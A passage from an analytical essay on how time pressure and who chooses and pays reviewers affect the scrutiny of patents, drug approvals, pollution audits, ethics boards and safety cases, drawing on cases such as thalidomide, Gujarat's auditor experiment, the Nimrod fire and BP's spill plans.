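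Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's hours would cost $660 million a year, or about $1,500 per application. The office would then grant 27% fewer patents, whereas Lemley had assumed 10%. They estimated yearly savings of $904 million: $491 million in lawsuits, $112 million in challenges before the office's own appeal board, and $301 million in applicants' legal fees, because better first reviews should mean fewer rounds of argument.

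Without the legal fees, the savings come to $603 million, which is less than the cost. The saving on lawsuits is also uncertain. Before discounting for the years until a case reaches court, it ranges from $432 million to $2.3 billion, depending on how much money is at stake in a typical case. But the estimate leaves out the harm that bad patents do to customers and competitors, and counting it would strengthen the case for more time. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, finds the argument persuasive overall but asks whether the office could hire that many more examiners of similar quality, and whether a pattern seen around promotions would hold if everyone's hours doubled.

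Patent owners have a different complaint. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quotes a critic who objected that nobody could expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000 and called the procedures for challenging patents rigged. If the procedures are rigged, the loss of a patent in a later challenge is poor evidence that its examiner made a mistake. The comparison with foreign offices avoids this problem.

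Lemley's argument for limited patent review applies poorly to safety documents. Courts can cancel a bad patent years later, at some expense, but no later review can undo an explosion. Reviewers also often can't tell in advance which safety documents will matter.

### Quotas and the queue

More time per patent application means fewer decisions unless the budget grows. With the same staff, doubling the hours per application would halve the roughly 430,000 decisions a year in Frakes and Wasserman's calculation and add about 215,000 applications to the queue each year. The queue already held 776,995 unexamined applications on 6 April 2026, down from 837,928 in January 2025, according to IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026).

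A long queue may itself make patent examiners more lenient. The US patent office can never finally reject an application, because the applicant can always file again, and Wasserman told the Senate that repeat filings made up over 40% of the backlog. Granting an application avoids the extra work that a rejection often creates. She cited her research with Frakes, which found that the office granted patents more readily when it was under strain from its backlog and finances.

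Examiners also have personal targets. According to USPTO slides, each application is worth two "counts", with the most credit for the first decision, and the office compares the hours an examiner earns from counts with the hours worked. In focus groups for *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, nearly 50 examiners said they put output ahead of the quality of their reviews.

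Since October 2025, examiners have had to reach 100% of their production goal, up from 95%, according to Datta and Shinbashi (2026), lawyers who follow the USPTO for clients. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners said quality would slip. It probably will, but only slightly. For an examiner who was only just meeting the old standard, the change cuts the time per application by about 5%. If halving the time raises the grant rate by 10 to 19 percentage points, a 5% cut would raise it by about one point.

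### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Drug reviewers at the FDA once worked under a rule even more favourable to applicants. The agency had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She and her colleagues thought it was weak because it relied more on doctors' favourable impressions than on careful studies and contained too little information about how the body absorbs the drug. Kelsey told the company that the application was incomplete. When Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day review period began, and she found that material inadequate as well.

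This went on for over a year, while Merrell pressed Kelsey and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *BMJ* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She asked Merrell for evidence on the nerve damage, and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell dropped its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States, where some of the mothers had taken tablets Merrell had given doctors for trials.

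Kelsey noticed that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, although the file contained no mention of birth defects. The law let her declare the application incomplete, so she could use a completeness check to gain time for a substantive review. Without that option, she would have had to defend a formal refusal at a hearing or let the drug go on sale.

Drawing a general lesson from one case is risky, especially when people remember the case because the drug was so harmful. If thalidomide had been a good drug, Kelsey's requests would still have kept it from patients for more than a year, and probably nobody would know her name. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had failed to reply.

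### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Milder deadlines returned in 1992, when drug companies agreed to pay fees towards the cost of review and the FDA promised quicker answers. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. It could meet that promise by rejecting applications, and a drug did not automatically go on sale if the agency missed the deadline.

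To test whether the promise affected safety, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They counted how many the makers later withdrew for safety reasons or had to sell with a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In the paper's first version, this happened to 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

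The FDA disputed the study's data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that agency official Douglas Throckmorton said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, denied that deadlines had any effect on safety. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later* quotes her as saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, also published a letter from an FDA economist.

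Carpenter conceded in a 151-page memo that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records omitted many more. He also released his raw data. According to KFF Health News, the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 showed that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The gap had narrowed from 11 percentage points to 10.

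These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If deadlines made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Errors in the records are a bigger worry than chance. If five of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%. Throckmorton's claim is also hard to reconcile with a count of 88 drugs out of 314, so the two sides may have used different dates or definitions of "near".

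Even with perfect records, the study could not show that haste caused the problems, because drugs are not assigned to deadlines at random. Reviewers presumably clear the easy ones early, so those still pending when a deadline approaches may be riskier. The study is a reason to suspect that deadlines weaken scrutiny, but it is much weaker evidence than the patent data, since patent examiners get their applications more or less at random.

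Carpenter and his colleagues argued, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk. They did not recommend going back to slow reviews. Most agencies with a growing number of documents to review, including the EU's AI Office, face the same choice between hiring more staff and rushing reviews. More recently, the FDA has also given its staff an AI assistant.

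### Inspectors late in the day

A reviewer's schedule may also affect what they report. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place that had done badly or whose record was getting worse. The results at one place are not evidence about conditions at the next, so some of this difference is probably bias.

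Inspectors also found fewer violations later in their shifts and worked faster when they ran past their usual hours, according to *Meat inspection varies* (2018), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper. The researchers estimated that better schedules could reveal hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year across the United States. They also estimated that better schedules could prevent 19 million illnesses, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018). The illness figure is uncertain because it assumes that businesses would fix the additional violations and that the fixes would prevent illness.

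These inspectors were visiting sites rather than reading documents. A document reviewer can stop and resume the next morning more easily than an inspector at a restaurant can. Still, it would be easy to check whether document reviewers raise fewer objections to files they open late in the day or just after a very good file.

### Waiting time and reading time

Slow reviews also do harm. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that one more year of waiting for patents could cost the world economy close to $12 billion. The director of the USPTO claims that cutting the wait by a week adds about $35,000 to the value of an average US company, though he has an interest in making faster reviews look valuable.

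People can die waiting for a medicine to be approved. Suppose that a new drug would save 1,000 people a year. Another six months of review would then lead to about 500 deaths that the drug could have prevented. If approving the drug by mistake would kill 5,000 people before anyone withdrew it, the extra review is justified only if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 10 percentage points. Delaying a drug for a mild complaint does far less harm, so a much smaller gain in safety would justify the delay.

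A patent application can take several years, but its examiner works on it for about 19 hours. Even if the wait is only two years, 19 hours is about half of one per cent of the roughly 4,000 working hours in that time. An office with enough staff could therefore cut most of the wait without shortening the examination. A deadline may help by making managers clear the queue, but it does damage when staff are already fully occupied and can only save time by reading less.

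Hurrying can also make the process longer. Jotwell describes an earlier study by Frakes and Wasserman in which examiners near their deadlines often wrote rushed, weak rejections, which led to more rounds of argument with applicants. Some waiting is useful because new evidence can arrive in the meantime. The letter about nerve damage and the reports of birth defects both appeared after Merrell had filed its application.

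In May 2025 a US executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on applications to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC can pause these deadlines only when the applicant is at fault. It has until November 2026 to finish writing the rules.

The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviewers' time. According to the order, this rewards the agency for dragging reviews out, so the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees that the NRC can recover. Past the cap, the agency must absorb the cost of each further question, which may give it an incentive to stop too early. Under the order, unlike the drug law of 1960, an application isn't automatically approved if the agency fails to respond.

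The NRC is already working faster. In December 2025 its staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. TerraPower had applied before the order and still needs a separate licence to operate the reactor, so its case is an early sign of the new pace but doesn't fully test the rules.

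Nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the staff cut nine months of waiting or of scrutiny. The agency's bills could help, because they record how many hours its reviewers worked. If fast and slow reviews of similar reactors took about the same number of hours, the deadlines mostly removed idle time. Far fewer hours in the fast reviews would be more worrying, although it could also mean that the reviewers had stopped asking questions that didn't matter.

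## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Unlike the invented reviewer who skipped an extra day of reading, many real reviewers can lose money by reporting a fault, because the company whose work they review chose them, pays them and can hire someone else next year. Suppose a reviewer makes a profit of 10,000 a year from a client who would otherwise stay for five more years, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that client by 60 percentage points. An honest unfavourable report then costs the reviewer 30,000 on average. If a regulator checks one report in five and always recognises a false one, the penalty for a false report must exceed 150,000 to make honesty more profitable. If it checks one in fifty, the penalty must exceed 1.5 million.

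Who chooses the reviewer may matter more than who pays. A company that has to pay a fixed fee to a reviewer it didn't choose has little influence over that reviewer. But if the company chooses, the reviewer has a reason to please it even when someone else pays. Even reviewers whom money can't sway differ in strictness, and a company with a free choice will tend to pick a lenient one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

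The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some plants got their auditors, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant covered by the experiment hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed the regulator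 to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

In practice, plants could buy a favourable report cheaply. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. The plants' owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

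The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

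In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. For particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases, auditors at these plants had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 41% within it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors were making up readings within the limit instead of measuring.

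Across all pollutants, the gap between auditors and back-checkers was much smaller under the changed system:

| | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

These figures imply that the auditors detected at most about 35% of violations under the old system (15.5 of 44.3 per 100 readings) and at most 86% under the changed one. These are rough upper bounds because they assume that every violation the auditors reported was real.

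Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checker was, so some may have run their filters properly only for the audit. That could account for part of the gap under the old system, but it can't easily explain why the gap shrank, because plants under the changed system also knew their audit dates. Pollution also varies from day to day, but this would make auditors' readings too high about as often as too low.

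Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the changed system. The changed terms of the job therefore made the same firms more truthful, rather than only attracting better auditors.

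### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the changed system, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise this estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

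The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. A plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

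Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does and could count only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which change made auditors honest?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses, because every plant under the changed system got the whole package. Testing each part alone would have needed many more plants, and some parts would probably have failed alone. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors would want to be known as lenient. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

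There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the changed system. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under that system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonuses mattered. But they also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would measure accuracy. Some auditors may have realised only then that someone was really comparing the numbers, and they might have become more careful without a bonus.

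Back-checks may also have improved reporting on their own. Among plants that still chose and paid their auditors, reports were more accurate when the audit firm had recently had a back-check at one of these plants. The researchers describe this evidence as tentative.

A regulator deciding whether to copy the whole package may not need to know which part produced the result. That matters more to someone who can change only one thing, such as who pays. The experiment doesn't show that moving the payment to a central fund would be enough on its own, and the researchers' reasoning suggests that it wouldn't be.

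Safety documents are also harder to back-check than chimneys. In Gujarat, two people measured the same thing and compared numbers. A second reviewer can rerun a test in a safety case, but the two reviewers may disagree in good faith about whether the results support the conclusion, as the two NeurIPS committees often did about papers. Reviewers who earn a bonus for agreeing with the back-checker could then learn to guess what the back-checker thinks. It would be better to reward them for finding planted faults, because the right answer is known in advance.

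### An invented device and three ethics boards

Ethics boards are a closer comparison to document review. In the United States, an ethics board, officially called an institutional review board, has to approve human trials of experimental drugs and devices before they begin. Universities and hospitals run many of these boards for their own researchers. Independent boards review research for other organisations, which can compare boards before choosing one.

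In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had tested three independent boards. The investigators invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery, and used information from the internet to write a deliberately vague trial plan. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators also forged a medical licence and a CV for the researcher who would run the trial.

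One board approved the plan unanimously. According to its minutes, members thought the device was "probably very safe". The board's only substantial request was to rewrite the consent form for a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's database would have turned up no such clearance. The board also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

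The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the animal results, and its manager later said she had worried about infection and even sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to it. The other wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. One of its members told GAO that the plan contained no evidence that the device was safe to implant and called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

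None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV. The two careful boards did not detect the fraud, but they stopped the trial because they noticed that important evidence of safety was missing. Kelsey had withheld approval of thalidomide for much the same reason.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. According to a congressman cited in PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*, Coast had approved all 356 trial plans it reviewed in the previous five years, all but one unanimously. If each plan had had even a 2% chance of rejection, the chance of Coast approving all 356 would have been less than one in a thousand.

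Like any approval rate, Coast's is weaker evidence than it looks. GAO's investigators withdrew their proposal from both boards that objected, so those boards' final decisions might not include a rejection either. The stronger evidence against Coast is what it approved and how little it asked for first. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules and later closed.

### What one undercover test can establish

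A single approval proves that a bad plan could get through, but not how often this happens. Even if GAO had picked the boards at random, one approval from three would be statistically compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO picked three boards with relatively light initial paperwork, which may have made it more likely to find a careless one.

The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* quotes a professor who calculated that a million research subjects would be at risk if 10% of about 10,000 boards were bad. The 10% was his assumption, not a result of the test.

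The test is also weak evidence about whether payment was to blame. All three boards were independent of the invented company, which was a potential customer, and two of them still refused to approve the plan. GAO didn't send it to any university boards, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

The investigators also set up their own ethics board, with invented officials and a mailbox instead of an office. They advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent them a plan to add a new clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Five other companies made enquiries. This test is better evidence than the first about how companies choose reviewers, because at least one company was willing to use a board it can't have checked very thoroughly. But that company may have wanted only a quick answer to a routine request, rather than a lenient reviewer.

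The investigators had registered the fake board with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) through an online form, and they advertised it as "HHS approved". The department later approved an application in which the invented company named the fake board as its reviewer. Three employees handled around 600 registrations and applications a month without checking whether the information was true. The office responsible has since added a notice to its website saying that registration doesn't mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

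### Who checks the ethics boards?

Independent boards' share of research on certain experimental drugs has grown since the test, from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Mergers, partly driven by private equity investors, reduced the number of these boards. Senator Warren's office (2023) presented the report as evidence that private equity had made conflicts of interest worse. GAO could not show whether reviews had got worse, because neither of the agencies that oversee the boards had ever assessed how well boards protect people.

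The two agencies are the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the health department. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed about 133 inspections a year and OHRP about seven, while there were about 2,300 boards in total. The agencies' inspectors mainly check whether boards follow the regulations. When the FDA sent warnings or imposed restrictions, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. An inspector who checked only whether Coast kept minutes would have found that it did, including minutes of its unanimous vote for the imaginary device.

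The FDA reached its most serious finding in 4% of all inspections and 7% of those at independent boards. This is weak evidence that independent boards are worse, because the FDA doesn't choose boards for inspection at random and a board with tidy paperwork may still give poor reviews.

GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure effectiveness and suggested mock trial plans as one option. The agencies consulted experts and held public meetings but adopted no new measure. GAO nevertheless closed the recommendation as implemented. The FDA has made more progress on the number of inspections. In 2024 it found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection, and it now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Staff cuts have slowed similar work at the Office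 for Human Research Protections.

### Auditors of supplier factories

Factory audits provide a much larger set of cases, although nobody ran an experiment. Big brands often require suppliers to meet a code of conduct on working conditions, and audit firms inspect the factories. Either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarise their analysis of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, and also when the audit team had visited the same supplier before.

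Both results fit the idea that auditors are lenient with clients they depend on or have come to know. But brands may be more willing to pay for audits of factories they already distrust, and those factories would have more violations to find. A returning team may also find less because the factory fixed the problems the team reported last time. Statistical adjustments can reduce such differences but can't rule them out as random assignment would, so these results are mainly useful as support for the Gujarat experiment, because they show a similar pattern in another industry and many other countries.

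The factory study also suggests that competence matters apart from incentives. Teams with less experience or training reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the researchers' account of an earlier version of the study, found that training in auditing made a difference but higher educational qualifications did not. But in the *BMJ* experiment, training barely improved reviewers' detection rate. The results may differ because auditors get longer or more practical training than the journal reviewers did, or because audit firms send their best-trained people to the factories with the most problems.

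### In defence of paid and returning reviewers

A reviewer who returns every year needs less time to learn how the company works and has more time to test its claims. Suppose a reviewer has 40 days for each review and needs 30 of them to learn about the company in the first year but only five to catch up in each later year. A new reviewer every year would have ten days left for testing. A reviewer who stayed for three years would have ten days in the first year and 35 in each of the next two, an average of nearly 27. Even if the returning reviewer became too friendly with the company's staff, they could still find more faults than a new reviewer would.

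The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance presents the factory results as support for rotating auditors. But rotation alone had not worked in Gujarat, where the old rules already required plants to change auditors after three years. Plants still chose the replacement, so a reputation for leniency continued to help auditors get work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn a client's business, a regulator could assign them for longer than a year. This would preserve most of what they learn without letting the company choose its auditor.

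Reputation can also restrain reviewers whom companies pay. A large audit firm with many clients may lose more from one exposed failure than it could gain by pleasing one client. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake, even though reputation ought to work best in a business like credit rating, which has a few famous firms.

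A company has reason to pay for a reviewer known to be strict only if somebody treats that reviewer's approval differently from a lenient one's. Investors, insurers, or a regulator that reads the reports might do so. Gujarat's regulator distrusted all the audit reports, so a plant had little to gain from an honest one.

Reviewers who don't sell their services have conflicts of interest too. A university's ethics board is part of an institution that wants the research to go ahead. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* warned in 1996 that pressures on time and resources were weakening such local boards, and Kutz notes that some boards at the time spent only one or two minutes on each review. In 2013 federal officials concluded that the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had approved inadequate consent forms for a study of oxygen levels in premature babies. The forms did not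 describe all the foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in the group that received less oxygen.

A reviewer who takes no fee may still want the company to grant access again next year, so the independence of AI reviewers such as Accenture and METR depends only partly on who funds them. Government reviewers don't need to win clients, but they may hesitate to delay a project that the politicians they answer to want. They may also hand the work back to the company, as US aviation officials did with much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because government inspectors were not keeping pollution down.

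## What happened when faulty safety documents were approved?

The Gujarat experiment measured how often auditors reported false readings, but it can't show how a particular document got past the people who should have checked it. That usually comes out only after a disaster, when investigators can demand the paperwork and question whoever signed it. They did this after a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006, an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and two new Boeing airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Each time, somebody had approved a document stating that the danger was under control or that the company could cope with it.

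### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct around 1969, added to it around 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling around 1989.

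A good safety case would have revealed this. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence had to check BAE's work and then complete the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

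BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified". Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire at the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. According to Haddon-Cave, it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved.

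BAE's silence only partly excuses the reviewers, who could have read its reports. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them and sent someone inadequately briefed to the most important meeting. The ministry's project team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

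Anyone could have noticed quickly, without an engineering degree, that the work was unfinished. If 40% of the hazards were open, a person who checked five at random had a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard.

The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73, the hazard that proved fatal, as "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought plainly wrong. Careful reading at the handover would have shown that the document was unfinished, but someone would still have had to assess the fire risk competently.

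### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought work on the safety case suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved had already decided the aircraft was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying was real evidence for the assumption, and arguably better than a consultant's diagram. But the permanent refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, dated only from about 1989, so in 2004 the relevant record was closer to 15 years. The RAF had also been flying the fleet harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. Even if the modified fleet could be expected to lose one aircraft this way every 20 years on average, it would have had a 47% chance of getting through its first 15 years without such a loss.

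Other warnings might not have been apparent from the paperwork alone. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had got used to it. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, probably knew more than anyone about how the aircraft behaved in service, but they did not help write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

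Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, whose logistics branch had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of his review that covers this period, describes how resources kept shrinking while demands on the fleet grew. These pressures probably distracted the project team from safety, but they are a weaker excuse for not reading the reports. The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and reading it would have taken little time or money by comparison.

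Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod was an isolated case. He found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance, and he pointed to similar evidence from an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash. A former railway inspector had told that inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them to think. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", because an author who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe tends to find that it is. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement issued seven weeks after his report, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, now uses the Nimrod as an example of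 what to avoid.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Companies had to submit a spill response plan when they applied for permits to drill in deep water, and in 2009 the federal government had approved BP's 582-page regional plan and its 52-page plan for the rig. An Associated Press analysis quoted in Harper's *Don't Try Contacting BP's Wildlife Expert* (2010) found that both plans vastly understated the danger and overstated BP's readiness.

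BP's regional oil spill response plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live near the Gulf. It named Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, it also gave wrong telephone numbers for several marine biologists and out-of-service numbers for the offices that help stranded marine mammals in Louisiana and Florida.

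The walruses were the least important of these mistakes, though they became famous because they were funny. A response team can ignore an animal that isn't there, but a dead telephone line could delay it for hours in an emergency. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from a group that supports environmental whistleblowers, complained about the most serious fault, which was that the plan contained nothing on how to deal with a deepwater blowout.

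The plan also made a spill look nearly harmless. PR Watch's *BP's Government-Approved, Fake Spill Response Plan* describes scenarios in which beaches stayed pristine and birds and fish escaped harm, even in a spill ten times as bad as the one then under way seemed to be. In HuffPost's *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges*, critics accuse BP of wildly underestimating the worst case. The two accounts are consistent only if the critics meant the damage rather than the volume of oil.

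### Five plans from one template

On 15 June 2010 a congressional committee compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. A small Texas subcontractor had written all five, each more than 500 pages long. Wolfarth, writing for PR Watch, reports that Representative Ed Markey called them 90% identical, and that the covers used the same photographs in different tints. Four of the plans mentioned walruses. Three listed Lutz according to the Press Herald, and four according to Mother Jones.

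As Wolfarth points out, there is nothing wrong with companies planning similar responses to similar accidents. If one company knows how to contain a spill, the others should copy its method. But copying spreads mistakes, and an official who has accepted a passage once will probably read it less closely the next time. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus!* says that BP took text from a plan for drilling in the Arctic, which would explain why its Gulf plan mentions walruses. PR Watch says only that parts may have come from a plan for Alaska.

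PEER inferred from these errors that no regulator had seriously read the plan, and the Center for Progressive Reform called the approval a rubber stamp. Both are campaigning organisations, and neither observed the review. An official could have concentrated on booms and skimmers and skipped the wildlife, or noticed the walruses and decided they didn't justify sending the plan back. The missing blowout section is harder to explain this way, since anyone interested in containing oil would want to know how BP meant to stop the flow. Perhaps the official thought that belonged in another document. Either way, the review was cursory, because it let a serious fault through.

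The plans went to the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior. A presidential commission later concluded that the agency's money and technical expertise had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. That may be why nobody asked how to close a well a mile below the surface, a hard question even for a specialist.

The time needed to read the plans is a poor reason for missing the mistaken reference to walruses. At two minutes a page, BP's regional plan would have taken about 19 hours to read, roughly the time a US patent examiner spends on one application. If the plans were 90% identical, an official who had read one could have used software to find the differences and read only 50 pages or so from each of the other four.

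The plan didn't cause the blowout, and nobody knows how much oil a better one would have kept out of the Gulf. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House energy committee, said none of the five companies had an adequate plan for such a spill, according to Oil Change International. In an honest plan, the company might therefore have admitted that the industry didn't know how to stop a deepwater blowout quickly. That would have helped officials decide whether to let companies drill.

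### How MCAS grew

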